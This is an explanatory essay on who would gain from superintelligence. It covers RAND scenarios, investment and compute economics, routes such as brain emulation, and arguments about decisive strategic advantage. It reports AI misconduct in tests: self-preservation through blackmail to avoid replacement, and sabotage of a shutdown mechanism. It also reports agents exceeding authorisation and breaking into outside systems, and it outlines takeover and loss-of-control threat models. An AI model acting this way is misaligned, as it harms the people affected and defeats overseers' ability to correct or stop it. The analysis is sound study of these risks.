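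In Authoritarian Advantage, China becomes dominant because it is ahead in using AI throughout its economy and society. AI also helps its leaders with the old problem of subordinates telling a dictator what he wants to hear. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and loses influence abroad.

Pavel and colleagues chose these scenarios because their effects would be large, and warn that they are not predictions or a list of the most probable futures. The United States gains in two of the eight cells, but this does not mean it has a one-in-four chance of gaining. Most of their interviewees were AI experts, and any blind spots those experts share could have carried over into the scenarios.

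The grid measures states' power relative to each other, which can hide who benefits. Cold War 2 counts as a gain for US adversaries because the United States loses its military and economic edge, though both sides might become much richer. In Authoritarian Advantage, the Chinese state gains, but a Chinese dissident under near-perfect surveillance does not. Pavel and colleagues found that their interviewees resisted reducing the outcome to the United States "winning" or "losing".

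Centralisation and geopolitics also influence each other, so the cells are not independent. For example, export controls on chips could keep AGI in a few hands, while cheaper training would make those controls less effective.

### Loss of control

In RAND's scenario The AGI Coup, a few companies race ahead, their safeguards fail, and AI systems coordinate to pursue their own goals. Governments and companies rely on these systems so heavily that nobody can switch them off. This is close to what the extinction doctrine predicts, except that people survive under AI rule.

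The argument for expecting something like this is that most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and more computers, and harder to achieve after someone switches you off. So a superintelligence whose goal differed from what its developers intended would have reasons to gather resources and resist correction. It would also be better at planning than the people trying to stop it, and once it had secured itself, nobody could give it a different goal. To get more computing power, it might cover farmland with data centres and power stations, and people would starve as a side effect, even if it did not hate them.

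The usual reply is that people can correct AI systems step by step. Pavel and colleagues point out that engineers devised many safeguards for nuclear reactors, aircraft and cars only after serious accidents. AI developers could learn from failures in weaker systems, and some plan to use each generation of AI to help design and oversee the next. Pavel and colleagues think this could make systems increasingly reliable, but that errors could also compound and produce systems that are highly capable but unreliable.

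Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten generations has a 5% chance of acquiring a dangerous flaw. If nobody could repair them, the chance of getting through all ten generations safely would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). If people caught and fixed nine out of ten flaws before they did serious harm, the chance would be about 95% (0.995¹⁰). The reply therefore depends on people noticing flaws in time, and on the worst flaws not appearing first in a system that is already too strong to stop. A superintelligence that understood its situation might also behave well until people could no longer correct it.

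Existing systems have misbehaved in tests. Amadori and colleagues cite one test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often tried to blackmail the engineer. In another, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Researchers set up these situations to see what the models would do, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

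OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that, in 2026, their agents exceeded their authorisation during security evaluations and broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Both companies then paused some work and strengthened their safeguards. This partly supports the step-by-step view, since people could still stop the agents and learn from what had happened. But the companies responded after the break-ins, and proponents of the extinction doctrine worry about a system for which a response afterwards would be too late.

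### AI systems as beneficiaries

If AI systems took control, they would be winners, but if they had no experiences, their control would benefit nobody. Even if they had experiences, it is unclear what benefiting would mean, because we cannot compare how a superintelligent system fares with how it would have fared without superintelligence. A more useful test is whether its existence is good for it.

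In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for minds that would get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. A digital mind might need very little to live on, or run so fast that it fits many years of experience into one calendar year. It might also be designed to feel more pleasure than any human can. People could create such minds deliberately, so AI systems could benefit enormously even if humans never lost control.

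If everyone's welfare counts equally, it seems to follow that digital minds should get everything. Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who cares only about total welfare would get nearly everything they wanted. Humans could do well too, but if they own everything today, the economy would have to grow 10,000-fold for their share to be worth as much as what they have now.

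Humans would then depend on the digital minds to respect the agreement, since those minds would hold nearly all the resources. People might also be wrong about which systems have experiences. They could mistreat billions of minds that do, or give almost everything to systems that feel nothing, which would benefit no one.

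## How does the level of investment decide which paths are plausible?

All of these accounts assume somebody pays for the work. How much they pay affects which technology could reach superintelligence first and how many developers can afford to compete.

### Routes to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a post from the online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists the five routes the book considers: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Having several routes makes it more likely that at least one of them works.

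According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, unlikely to produce superintelligence. He thought enhancing people biologically, for example through genetic engineering, might produce a weak form of it. Smarter people and better-organised groups could also speed up work on AI and brain emulation.

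Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in great detail and building software that works the same way inside, and so behaves the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argued that researchers would need a complete record of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. They thought this was a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far away AI was, so in 2008 emulation looked like the easier route to plan.

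In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that many specialised services could together do everything people expect of a superintelligence. One service might design a chip and another test the design, without either having long-term goals of its own. We cannot judge from investment figures whether this is more likely than a single general system, because the same chips and data centres would support both.

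### The money behind AI and brain emulation

Machine AI now gets far more money than emulation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion. Most of that is for chips and data centres, though some is for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Its companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. On these figures, the four companies will spend more than 1,400 times as much this year as the world spends on basic neuroscience, and emulation gets only part of the neuroscience money. *Will whole brain emulation matter for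 the AI transition*, a forum post written with help from an AI model, guesses that emulation gets in the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

Emulation does benefit from some of the money spent on other things. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies it needs by who had a reason to pay for them. Computers would improve anyway because they have a mass market. Microscopes and image processing depended on research grants and small commercial niches. The last group had few uses outside emulation and few people working on it. It included machines to handle huge numbers of tissue samples and software to identify cell types automatically. Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress in this group would be the hardest to predict.

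This has held up fairly well. The main bottleneck today is data about real brains, rather than computers or algorithms. AI has helped researchers reconstruct brain wiring from images, and the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain.

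The four large technology companies could probably afford to emulate a human brain. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. The four companies together spend about $2 billion a day, so a $30 billion emulation would cost roughly two weeks of their spending.

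These estimates are very uncertain. Schons says that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. Extrapolating from current equipment prices, he estimates that mapping the human brain's wiring alone would cost about $100 billion, so his lower figure for the whole project seems to assume that those prices will fall.

Money would also speed up some parts of the work more than others. Sandberg and Bostrom note that extra funding can easily buy more microscopes and computers but does much less to improve scientists' understanding of neurons. Schons adds that chemistry and physics determine how long it takes to prepare brain tissue, no matter how good the AI planning the experiment is. A tenfold increase in funding would therefore not make emulation arrive ten times sooner.

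Companies also want to own what they pay for, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought a firm was unlikely to pursue emulation without a solid prospect of ownership. An investor might not end up with an emulation at all. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's design, before it produced even a crude digital person.

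Machine AI is therefore the most plausible route at present spending levels. This could change if governments banned advanced AI or progress stalled for decades. The forum post's author thinks that spending hundreds of billions on emulation would bring it meaningfully closer, but doubts that anyone will spend that much before AGI arrives.

### Who would gain from the other routes?

If emulation came first, owners of data centres would be among the first to gain. The same forum post estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. If each needed 20,000 and the world had 40 million such chips, all of them could run 2,000 emulations, and one per cent of them could run 20.

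Two thousand emulations would not put many people out of work, although copies of an outstanding scientist could be worth a great deal to whoever ran them. Workers would lose later, once running an emulation cost less than paying a salary. A person who licensed a scan of their brain might earn money from the copies, but probably not at first. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so no single person could claim to be the original. If the emulations had experiences, they could gain or lose too.

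Biological enhancement would take much longer, since genetically enhanced children would need decades to grow up and become researchers. Bostrom called it perhaps the most attractive path because more competent people would build the machines. The enhanced people would have legal rights, so no company could own their intelligence outright. Their families and countries would benefit first. Anyone who could not afford the treatment might fall behind, but governments would have years to subsidise it.

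Brain-computer interfaces would help the people who have them, including patients who cannot move or speak, even if Bostrom is right that they will not lead to superintelligence. Members of a network of people and tools do part of the thinking and can threaten to leave, so they would have some claim on the gains. The owner of the platform might still take most of the money.

Many companies could sell the AI services Drexler describes, and customers could switch between them, which would favour users over any single developer. But if all the services ran on models and data centres owned by three or four companies, those companies could raise prices and take much of the gain.

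### Why few developers can lead

In machine AI, high costs limit the number of competitors. Pavel and colleagues write that high resource requirements tend to favour centralisation, but that an unexpected breakthrough could quickly reverse this by making advanced AI cheap. The experts they interviewed regularly named centralisation as an important influence on which countries gain.

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Growth of 2.4-fold a year raises costs about 80-fold in five years, so a developer that could comfortably afford a leading model at the start would need a different source of money by the end.

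Developers also need data centres in which to run their models. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, gives the free cash flow of the four largest data-centre operators. Free cash flow is the cash left over after running costs and capital spending. The table puts it beside the plans that Fitzgerald collected:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
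|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Amazon plans to spend the most, but only about 30% of the total. High costs help explain why there are few leaders, but they don't show that there will be only one. A rich company can also still enter the race. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX has budgeted $88.1 billion for investment this year and $278 billion in 2027 for its Colossus data centres.

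The company that spends the most may not be the one that develops superintelligence. Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to other companies, including AI developers, so they could profit from a system that somebody else built. They could also lose heavily if their customers went bankrupt.

Following the leaders costs much less than leading. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to develop today and efficiency triples every year. After three years, developing the same capability would cost about $37 million ($1 billion ÷ 3³), which far more organisations could afford. A university with $10 million would have to wait a little over four years from today, but it might not have to develop anything if somebody released a comparable open-weight model.

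If the leader meanwhile triples its spending every year, then after three years it spends $27 billion and gets 27 times as much effective compute from each dollar. Its effective compute is then 729 times what it was at the start, while the follower with $37 million has only just reached the leader's starting point. A three-year-old capability may be good enough for a hospital that wants help with diagnosis, but useless to a government that wants to defend itself against the leader.

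### Can revenue sustain the spending?

Demand for AI is strong. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer said demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Some of the demand comes from AI developers that are themselves spending investors' money, so this demand is weaker evidence of lasting revenue than it looks.

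The spending has grown much faster than the cash that pays for it. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish financial news report, compares the four companies' capital spending with the cash from their operations over the first nine months of each year:

| January–September | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $401.7 billion | $257.4 billion | $144.3 billion |
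| 2026 | $498.0 billion | $496.7 billion | $1.3 billion |

The companies still have savings and can borrow, but their shareholders have started to notice the cost. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares in those nine months, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the same period of 2025. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, and Amazon's fell about 7%. Part of Alphabet's problem is that its AI answers and its Gemini chatbot still earn less from advertising than ordinary search links do, so AI could weaken the search business that is paying for it.

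Borrowing is growing too. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them with negative cash flow of about $163 billion. The spending therefore depends more on what lenders and shareholders believe about the future. This does not show that the investment is a mistake, because a profitable company can invest more than it earns for years.

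For a rough estimate of the revenue the companies might need, suppose they spend $730 billion every year on equipment that lasts five years. Each year's purchases add $146 billion to their annual costs, so by the fifth year depreciation reaches $730 billion a year. They would also have to pay for electricity and staff. The true figure is lower, because buildings last longer than chips and not all of the spending is on AI, but the companies would still need hundreds of billions of dollars of extra revenue every year.

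### How much would slower spending slow progress?

Developers can increase effective compute by spending more, by buying hardware that does more per dollar, or by finding better algorithms. These gains multiply:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in hardware performance per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that spending grows 3-fold a year, hardware improves 1.4-fold and algorithms improve 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 12.6-fold a year. The figure for algorithms is realistic for recent years. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year.

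If spending growth fell to 1.2-fold a year, effective compute would still grow about 5-fold a year, down from 12.6-fold. Such rates are usually compared on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase counts as an equal step. On that scale, the new pace is 64% of the old one (log 5.04 ÷ log 12.6).

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share of the original pace | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
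|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 12.6× | 100% | 2.7 years |
| 1.7× | 3× | 7.1× | 78% | 3.5 years |
| 1.2× | 3× | 5.0× | 64% | 4.3 years |
| 1.2× | 2× | 3.4× | 48% | 5.7 years |

The last row allows for the possibility that algorithmic progress itself needs compute. Researchers test new ideas by training models, and some ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. If developers could run fewer experiments, they would probably find fewer improvements. A shortage of compute might also push them to use their chips more efficiently, so the size of the overall effect is uncertain.

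The second row is closest to the recent growth in total capital spending. Fitzgerald notes that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 84% of their 2024 total. That implies they spent about $250 billion in 2024, so this year's plans imply growth of about 1.7-fold a year since then. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies a further increase of at most about 1.6-fold. Spending on training could grow faster than total capital spending for a while by taking a larger share of it, but only until it made up the whole total.

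### Can the spending keep growing?

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether shortages of electricity, chips or training data, or communication delays inside very large computers, would stop training runs from growing. It concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model with about 10,000 times as much compute as was used for GPT-4. Companies had already discussed data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers could also spread a training run across several sites so that no single local grid had to supply all the power.

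Epoch assessed what would be technically possible if investors were willing to pay hundreds of billions of dollars. Since then, the largest companies have shown they will spend that much on data centres, though not yet on a single training run. This supports Epoch's side of the argument but does not show that spending can keep multiplying.

The philosopher Toby Ord is more doubtful about the returns. He points out that, under the known scaling laws, a language model's prediction error falls very slowly as compute increases. If the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Ord has also argued that much of the more recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for the longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model.

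A small fall in prediction error can still be very valuable. A model that makes slightly fewer mistakes at each step might finish a long task that its predecessor always failed, and customers would pay far more for that than for slightly better predictions. So although Ord's argument is good evidence that progress through scaling is expensive, it is weaker evidence about whether customers will think the results are worth the price.

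Spending cannot keep growing at its present rate for long in an economy that grows at the usual rate. If the four companies' spending grew 1.7-fold a year from $730 billion, it would exceed $10 trillion after five years, about a third of what the United States now produces in a year. So either spending growth slows within a few years, or AI starts to raise economic output enough to pay for its own expansion. People who expect an intelligence explosion are in effect betting that AI will raise output this much before investors lose patience.

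### Four ways investment could go

If private investment continues to grow, superintelligence becomes more likely to arrive soon and to come from machine AI. This makes both the dominance and extinction doctrines more plausible, since both involve rapid progress and little time to prepare. Growing investment also supports the more dramatic versions of the replacement doctrine, because replacing expensive workers is one obvious way for companies to repay their investors. Gradual disempowerment becomes more plausible for the same reason. Accounts in which AGI is many decades away become less plausible. But with spending divided among several companies of similar size, a single winner would need some advantage besides money, such as a secret algorithm or government help.

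A crash would make the view of AI as a normal technology more plausible, because governments and workers would have more time to adapt. It would make early dominance and early extinction less likely, without ruling them out later. As the illustration above shows, effective compute could still grow quickly if spending only rose more slowly. Existing chips would also survive a crash, and creditors might sell them cheaply to followers.

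The companies that survived a crash would probably be those that did not depend on borrowing. Of the four in the table, only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the latest quarter, so a crash that ruined its rivals could leave it in a stronger position. A crash could also help countries whose governments fund AI regardless of profit. If AI stalled until the 2040s, brain emulation might have time to catch up, provided its own funding survived.

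Pavel and colleagues think that if AGI could not earn commercial returns, the US government would have to invest more aggressively to keep development going. They cite about $4.5 billion of government spending on AI in one year, which is less than 1% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. A government could also take over private data centres instead of building its own.

A state project of this kind would make dominance by one country more plausible, along with RAND's scenario in which the US government controls AGI and chooses who may share it. Shareholders might gain less, and citizens would face the risk of a sudden coup. But a government that did not need to sell a product could wait for better safeguards, unless it believed a rival government was about to overtake it. A project run by China's government would shift the odds towards the Chinese state in the same way.

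A cheap breakthrough would do the most to undermine the idea of a single winner. If anyone could build superintelligence for a few million dollars, a multipolar outcome would become much more plausible, and so would RAND's Wild Frontier, in which states lose power to companies and criminals. A treaty to stop development would be harder to enforce because inspectors could not find every small laboratory. That would also make the extinction doctrine more plausible, because the least careful developer alone might cause a disaster.

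Rich companies could also use the breakthrough once they learned of it, and they could run it on far more chips than anyone else. If more compute still produced better systems, the leaders would stay ahead even as everyone became more capable. Many actors would gain power only if some fixed level of capability was enough, for example to defend a country or to start automating AI research. If the discoverers already had large data centres and kept the method secret, a cheap breakthrough could make dominance more likely rather than less.

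## Could the first superintelligence stop later ones from being built?

A developer with a large enough lead might be able to stop its rivals from ever catching up. Amadori and colleagues describe this as a possible phase change, in which a leader that passes some level of capability could hold its lead indefinitely and turn it into a lasting global advantage. A leader with this ability might still choose not to use it, or rivals might deter it.

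### Bostrom's argument

The best-known version of the argument is in the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It has four premises:

1. One project is ahead of all the others.
2. Takeoff is short compared with that project's lead.
3. Much greater capability gives the project power in the outside world.
4. The project can use that power to keep rivals from catching up.

Someone is nearly always ahead in a technology race, so the size of the lead matters more than whether there is one. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The slower country succeeded roughly 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months after the first. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important technologies.

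He then compared those lags with different speeds of takeoff. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate. At speeds in between, either outcome is possible.

Even when two takeoffs overlap, one project can win outright. Suppose takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before the runner-up. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the leader's system. The system then reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and it becomes a strong superintelligence three months later, in month 12. The runner-up doesn't reach its own crossover until month 15, so the leader has a superintelligence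 for three months while the runner-up still depends on its human researchers.

Bostrom also thought a large lead could itself make the leader harder to catch. Followers usually catch up by copying, but one too far behind might not understand what it was copying, or might lack the equipment to use it. An AI system could also keep secrets better than a company, because its parts would have no reason to defect to a competitor.

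According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a post on how AI could let one actor dominate, systems like today's language models would take months to years to become strongly superintelligent. Several projects might then go through takeoff at the same time, which makes a single winner less likely. The post calls this a slow takeoff, but Bostrom reserved that term for one lasting many years or decades. A takeoff of several months falls between his fast and slow cases, and a single winner is still quite possible there.

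### What a lead is worth

If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months makes the leader more capable by a factor of

2^(L/d)

A four-month lead can therefore be a modest advantage or an enormous one:

| Capability doubles every | A four-month lead is a factor of |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 16 |
| half a month | 256 |

For comparison, effective compute that grows 12.6-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, doubles about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a developer four months ahead has about 2.3 times as much effective compute as its rival.

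Bostrom's reason for expecting shorter doubling times is a simple equation:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the system ÷ difficulty of improving it

At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. After a crossover point, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next one. If improvements stay equally difficult, capability grows exponentially. If they get easier as the system improves, growth is faster still. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months while people do the work. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable. He did not offer this as a forecast, and if good ideas became much harder to find, the doubling time could lengthen.

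It is also unclear how far ahead the leader would need to be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people who favour racing seem to imagine a level of AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. A very advanced system might well defeat a country that had only today's AI, but it might not defeat one whose system was almost as good, especially if that country had nuclear weapons.

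### Could one project outpace the rest of the world?

Christiano made the main objection in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group. He argued that a small group with better technology will normally still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, and will usually sell or lease the technology because it is more useful when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

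He wrote that in 2014, and budgets have grown a lot since then. Ten thousand times $1 billion is $10 trillion. A company that spends about $200 billion a year, as Amazon and Google now plan to, would need only a 50-fold increase to reach that. But its biggest rivals have grown too, so it would also have to get far ahead of several companies of about its own size.

One commenter replied to Christiano that the leader might not need to outproduce the whole world, because controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the strongest armies, could be enough. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave his imagined team smaller than the world's militaries.

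In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project could pull ahead without innovating faster than everyone else put together. In his model, each project can use every published idea plus its own secret ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 useful ideas a year, while the leader keeps another 12 a year secret and the runner-up keeps 10. After three years, the leader can use 336 ideas and the runner-up 330. The leader has more ideas to work with than any other project, even though the rest of the world has produced far more than it has.

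This works only if the secrets don't get out through leaks, spies, or products that competitors can copy. Kokotajlo thought leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, so they would happen only slightly more often than today even if AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb.

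Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how long a lead a project would need in order to dominate. Since the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have taken over the world. In a fight between warplanes built 30 years apart, for example, the newer ones would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years. He thought a one-year lead was normal for technology projects. Even if takeoff was gradual, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project or AI would gain the ability to dominate.

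He later decided that this argument contained a serious mistake. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he kept the conjecture that when progress speeds up, the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion, but he had missed that existing leads shrink as well. In the example above, the leader's six extra ideas put it about 20 days ahead, because the runner-up gains 110 ideas a year. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, the runner-up can gain six ideas in about two days, so the leader would need 60 extra ideas to stay 20 days ahead.

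The doubling formula gives the same result. Suppose progress speeds up eightfold, so that the doubling time falls from four months to half a month. A lead that consists of a fixed stock of secrets also shrinks from four months to half a month, so the leader is still ahead by a factor of 2. The factor would be 256 if the lead had stayed at four months.

Kokotajlo still thought that a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner. But he concluded that his corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely projects share in the acceleration, the harder it is for one of them to get far ahead. Bostrom's example of two overlapping takeoffs avoids this problem because each project's progress comes mostly from its own system. The runner-up follows the same path six months later, so it is still progressing slowly when the leader speeds up, and the leader stays six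 months ahead.

Much therefore depends on whether the leader shares its AI. A developer that used its best system only for its own research could preserve its lead, but it would give up revenue that its rivals could earn instead and spend on chips. If AI made the whole economy grow very fast, investors who could fund a secretive project one year might be too poor relative to its rivals to fund it three years later.

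A company might get around this by selling the use of its system without revealing how it works, as search engines do. But Hoffman notes that rich rivals could then use the leader's system to help build their own. A government could avoid the problem by taxing the growing AI industry and giving the money to a secret project.

### From capability to control

The leader would also have to turn its capability into control over other developers, and some definitions of a decisive strategic advantage already include that control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a country with powerful AI could reassure others, describes the advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes in every area of power and sustain that position indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines it as the ability, and plausibly the political will, to stop everyone else from developing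 stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. Anyone who has a decisive strategic advantage under either definition can stop later superintelligences, but it still has to be argued that building a superintelligence would give someone that advantage.

Most proposals for stopping later superintelligences rely on force, law or hardware. The dominance doctrine relies on military superiority, which Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide (*the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*). Kokotajlo suggests that a project able to take over the world might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that an international treaty with strong punishments could give a group of countries the same power without open violence.

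The first superintelligence could try to hold back later ones by controlling computing hardware. One commenter in KatjaGrace's group suggested that an AI that ran the world's computing infrastructure would not have to monitor everything, because it could limit how much processing power anyone else received. Another had objected that a dominant AI could hardly stop a weaker one from surviving in some remote niche. The reply was that it only had to stop the others from becoming too powerful. The leader could therefore keep later systems from challenging it even if it couldn't stop them from being built.

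To enforce a ban, the leader would have to find its rivals' projects. Bostrom thought AI research would be harder to monitor than brain emulation because it required only a personal computer. The size of today's training runs makes his worry less pressing, unless somebody finds a method that needs much less computing power.

Force also has limits. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* reports the criticism that developing a new weapon may take energy, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence, and that the weapon may not work properly the first time an army uses it. The United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 with far better technology than the Taliban, who were back in power when US forces left 20 years later.

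Commenters in the reading group also discussed historical examples on the other side, the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Some objected that the conquests owed much to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also win with allies, for instance by advising one side in a war between human factions.

If the leader is ahead by a factor of 256, it might find ways around most of these obstacles. If it is ahead by a factor of 2, it would probably face rivals with similar weapons and defences and their own AI advisers. So the claim that the most capable system would gain control is much more plausible after a fast takeoff than after a slow one.

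### Would a singleton last?

Suppose the first mover did block its rivals and form a singleton. Hoffman claims that singletons are always stable, because an established one would have the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent.

By definition, a world order is a singleton only while it can prevent threats to its supremacy. It is harder to tell whether any particular world order could keep that ability.

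Hoffman's framework treats agents with the same goals as a single agent and excludes cases where an AI destroys the world through poor judgement or a basic misunderstanding. Both assumptions favour stability. A superintelligence with thousands of perfectly loyal copies and no serious blind spots would be very hard to overthrow. A dictatorship that merely used superintelligence would be less secure, because dictators die and their successors may fight over who commands the AI.

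Bostrom makes a weaker claim than Hoffman. He thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He also says a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton could therefore end by letting distant settlements govern themselves.

In a comment on Hoffman's post, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the term should also cover a world in which actors with different goals cooperate so well that they behave as one. Hoffman agreed that the line between this and a peaceful multipolar world is blurry. A cooperative singleton looks less stable than a single AI, because a member that regretted the agreement could try to leave. Hoffman suggested the members might solve this by building an oversight system that could take over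 any of them but would do nothing except enforce the agreement. The singleton's stability would then depend on that system being as reliable as they hoped.

The blog Technically Exists raises a different objection in *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018). The post defines an inevitable threat as one that eventually eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, even if it can be delayed. A singleton that faces any such threat cannot last forever. This is a fair criticism of the word "always", but a singleton could still last for billions of years. Even one that lasted only two centuries would shape the whole lives of everyone born under it.

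### How large are the leads now?

No developer currently stays far ahead for long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the assumption that an early advantage in AI becomes a lasting one. It reports that the best American model was 9.3% ahead of its closest Chinese rival in January 2024, but only 1.7% ahead by February 2025. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a broad exam, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a set of mathematics problems. These figures are now old, and some of the narrowing may have come from the tests becoming too easy, since two models that both score nearly full marks look equally good.

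More recent rankings also show the lead moving between companies. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it that November. By September 2026 OpenAI led again with GPT-6 Astra. On a different index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an Anthropic model in early September, and a newer Anthropic model had passed both by the end of the month.

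Followers are not far behind either. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the leading closed model scored 58. But public rankings may understate the gaps, because they leave out systems that companies use only internally.

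A small lead could become more valuable if AI began to speed up AI research, and there are signs that this has started. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

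Even if the figure is right, it does not show how much faster research goes. Suppose research tasks have to happen one after another, and AI does 26% of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The research then takes 74% of the original time, so it is only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The speedup would become large only when AI did nearly all the work, reaching tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%.

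Epoch's index shows no clear sign of a further acceleration. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is only weak evidence against a coming acceleration, because better research methods take time to show up in released models, and Claude's role has increased only very recently.

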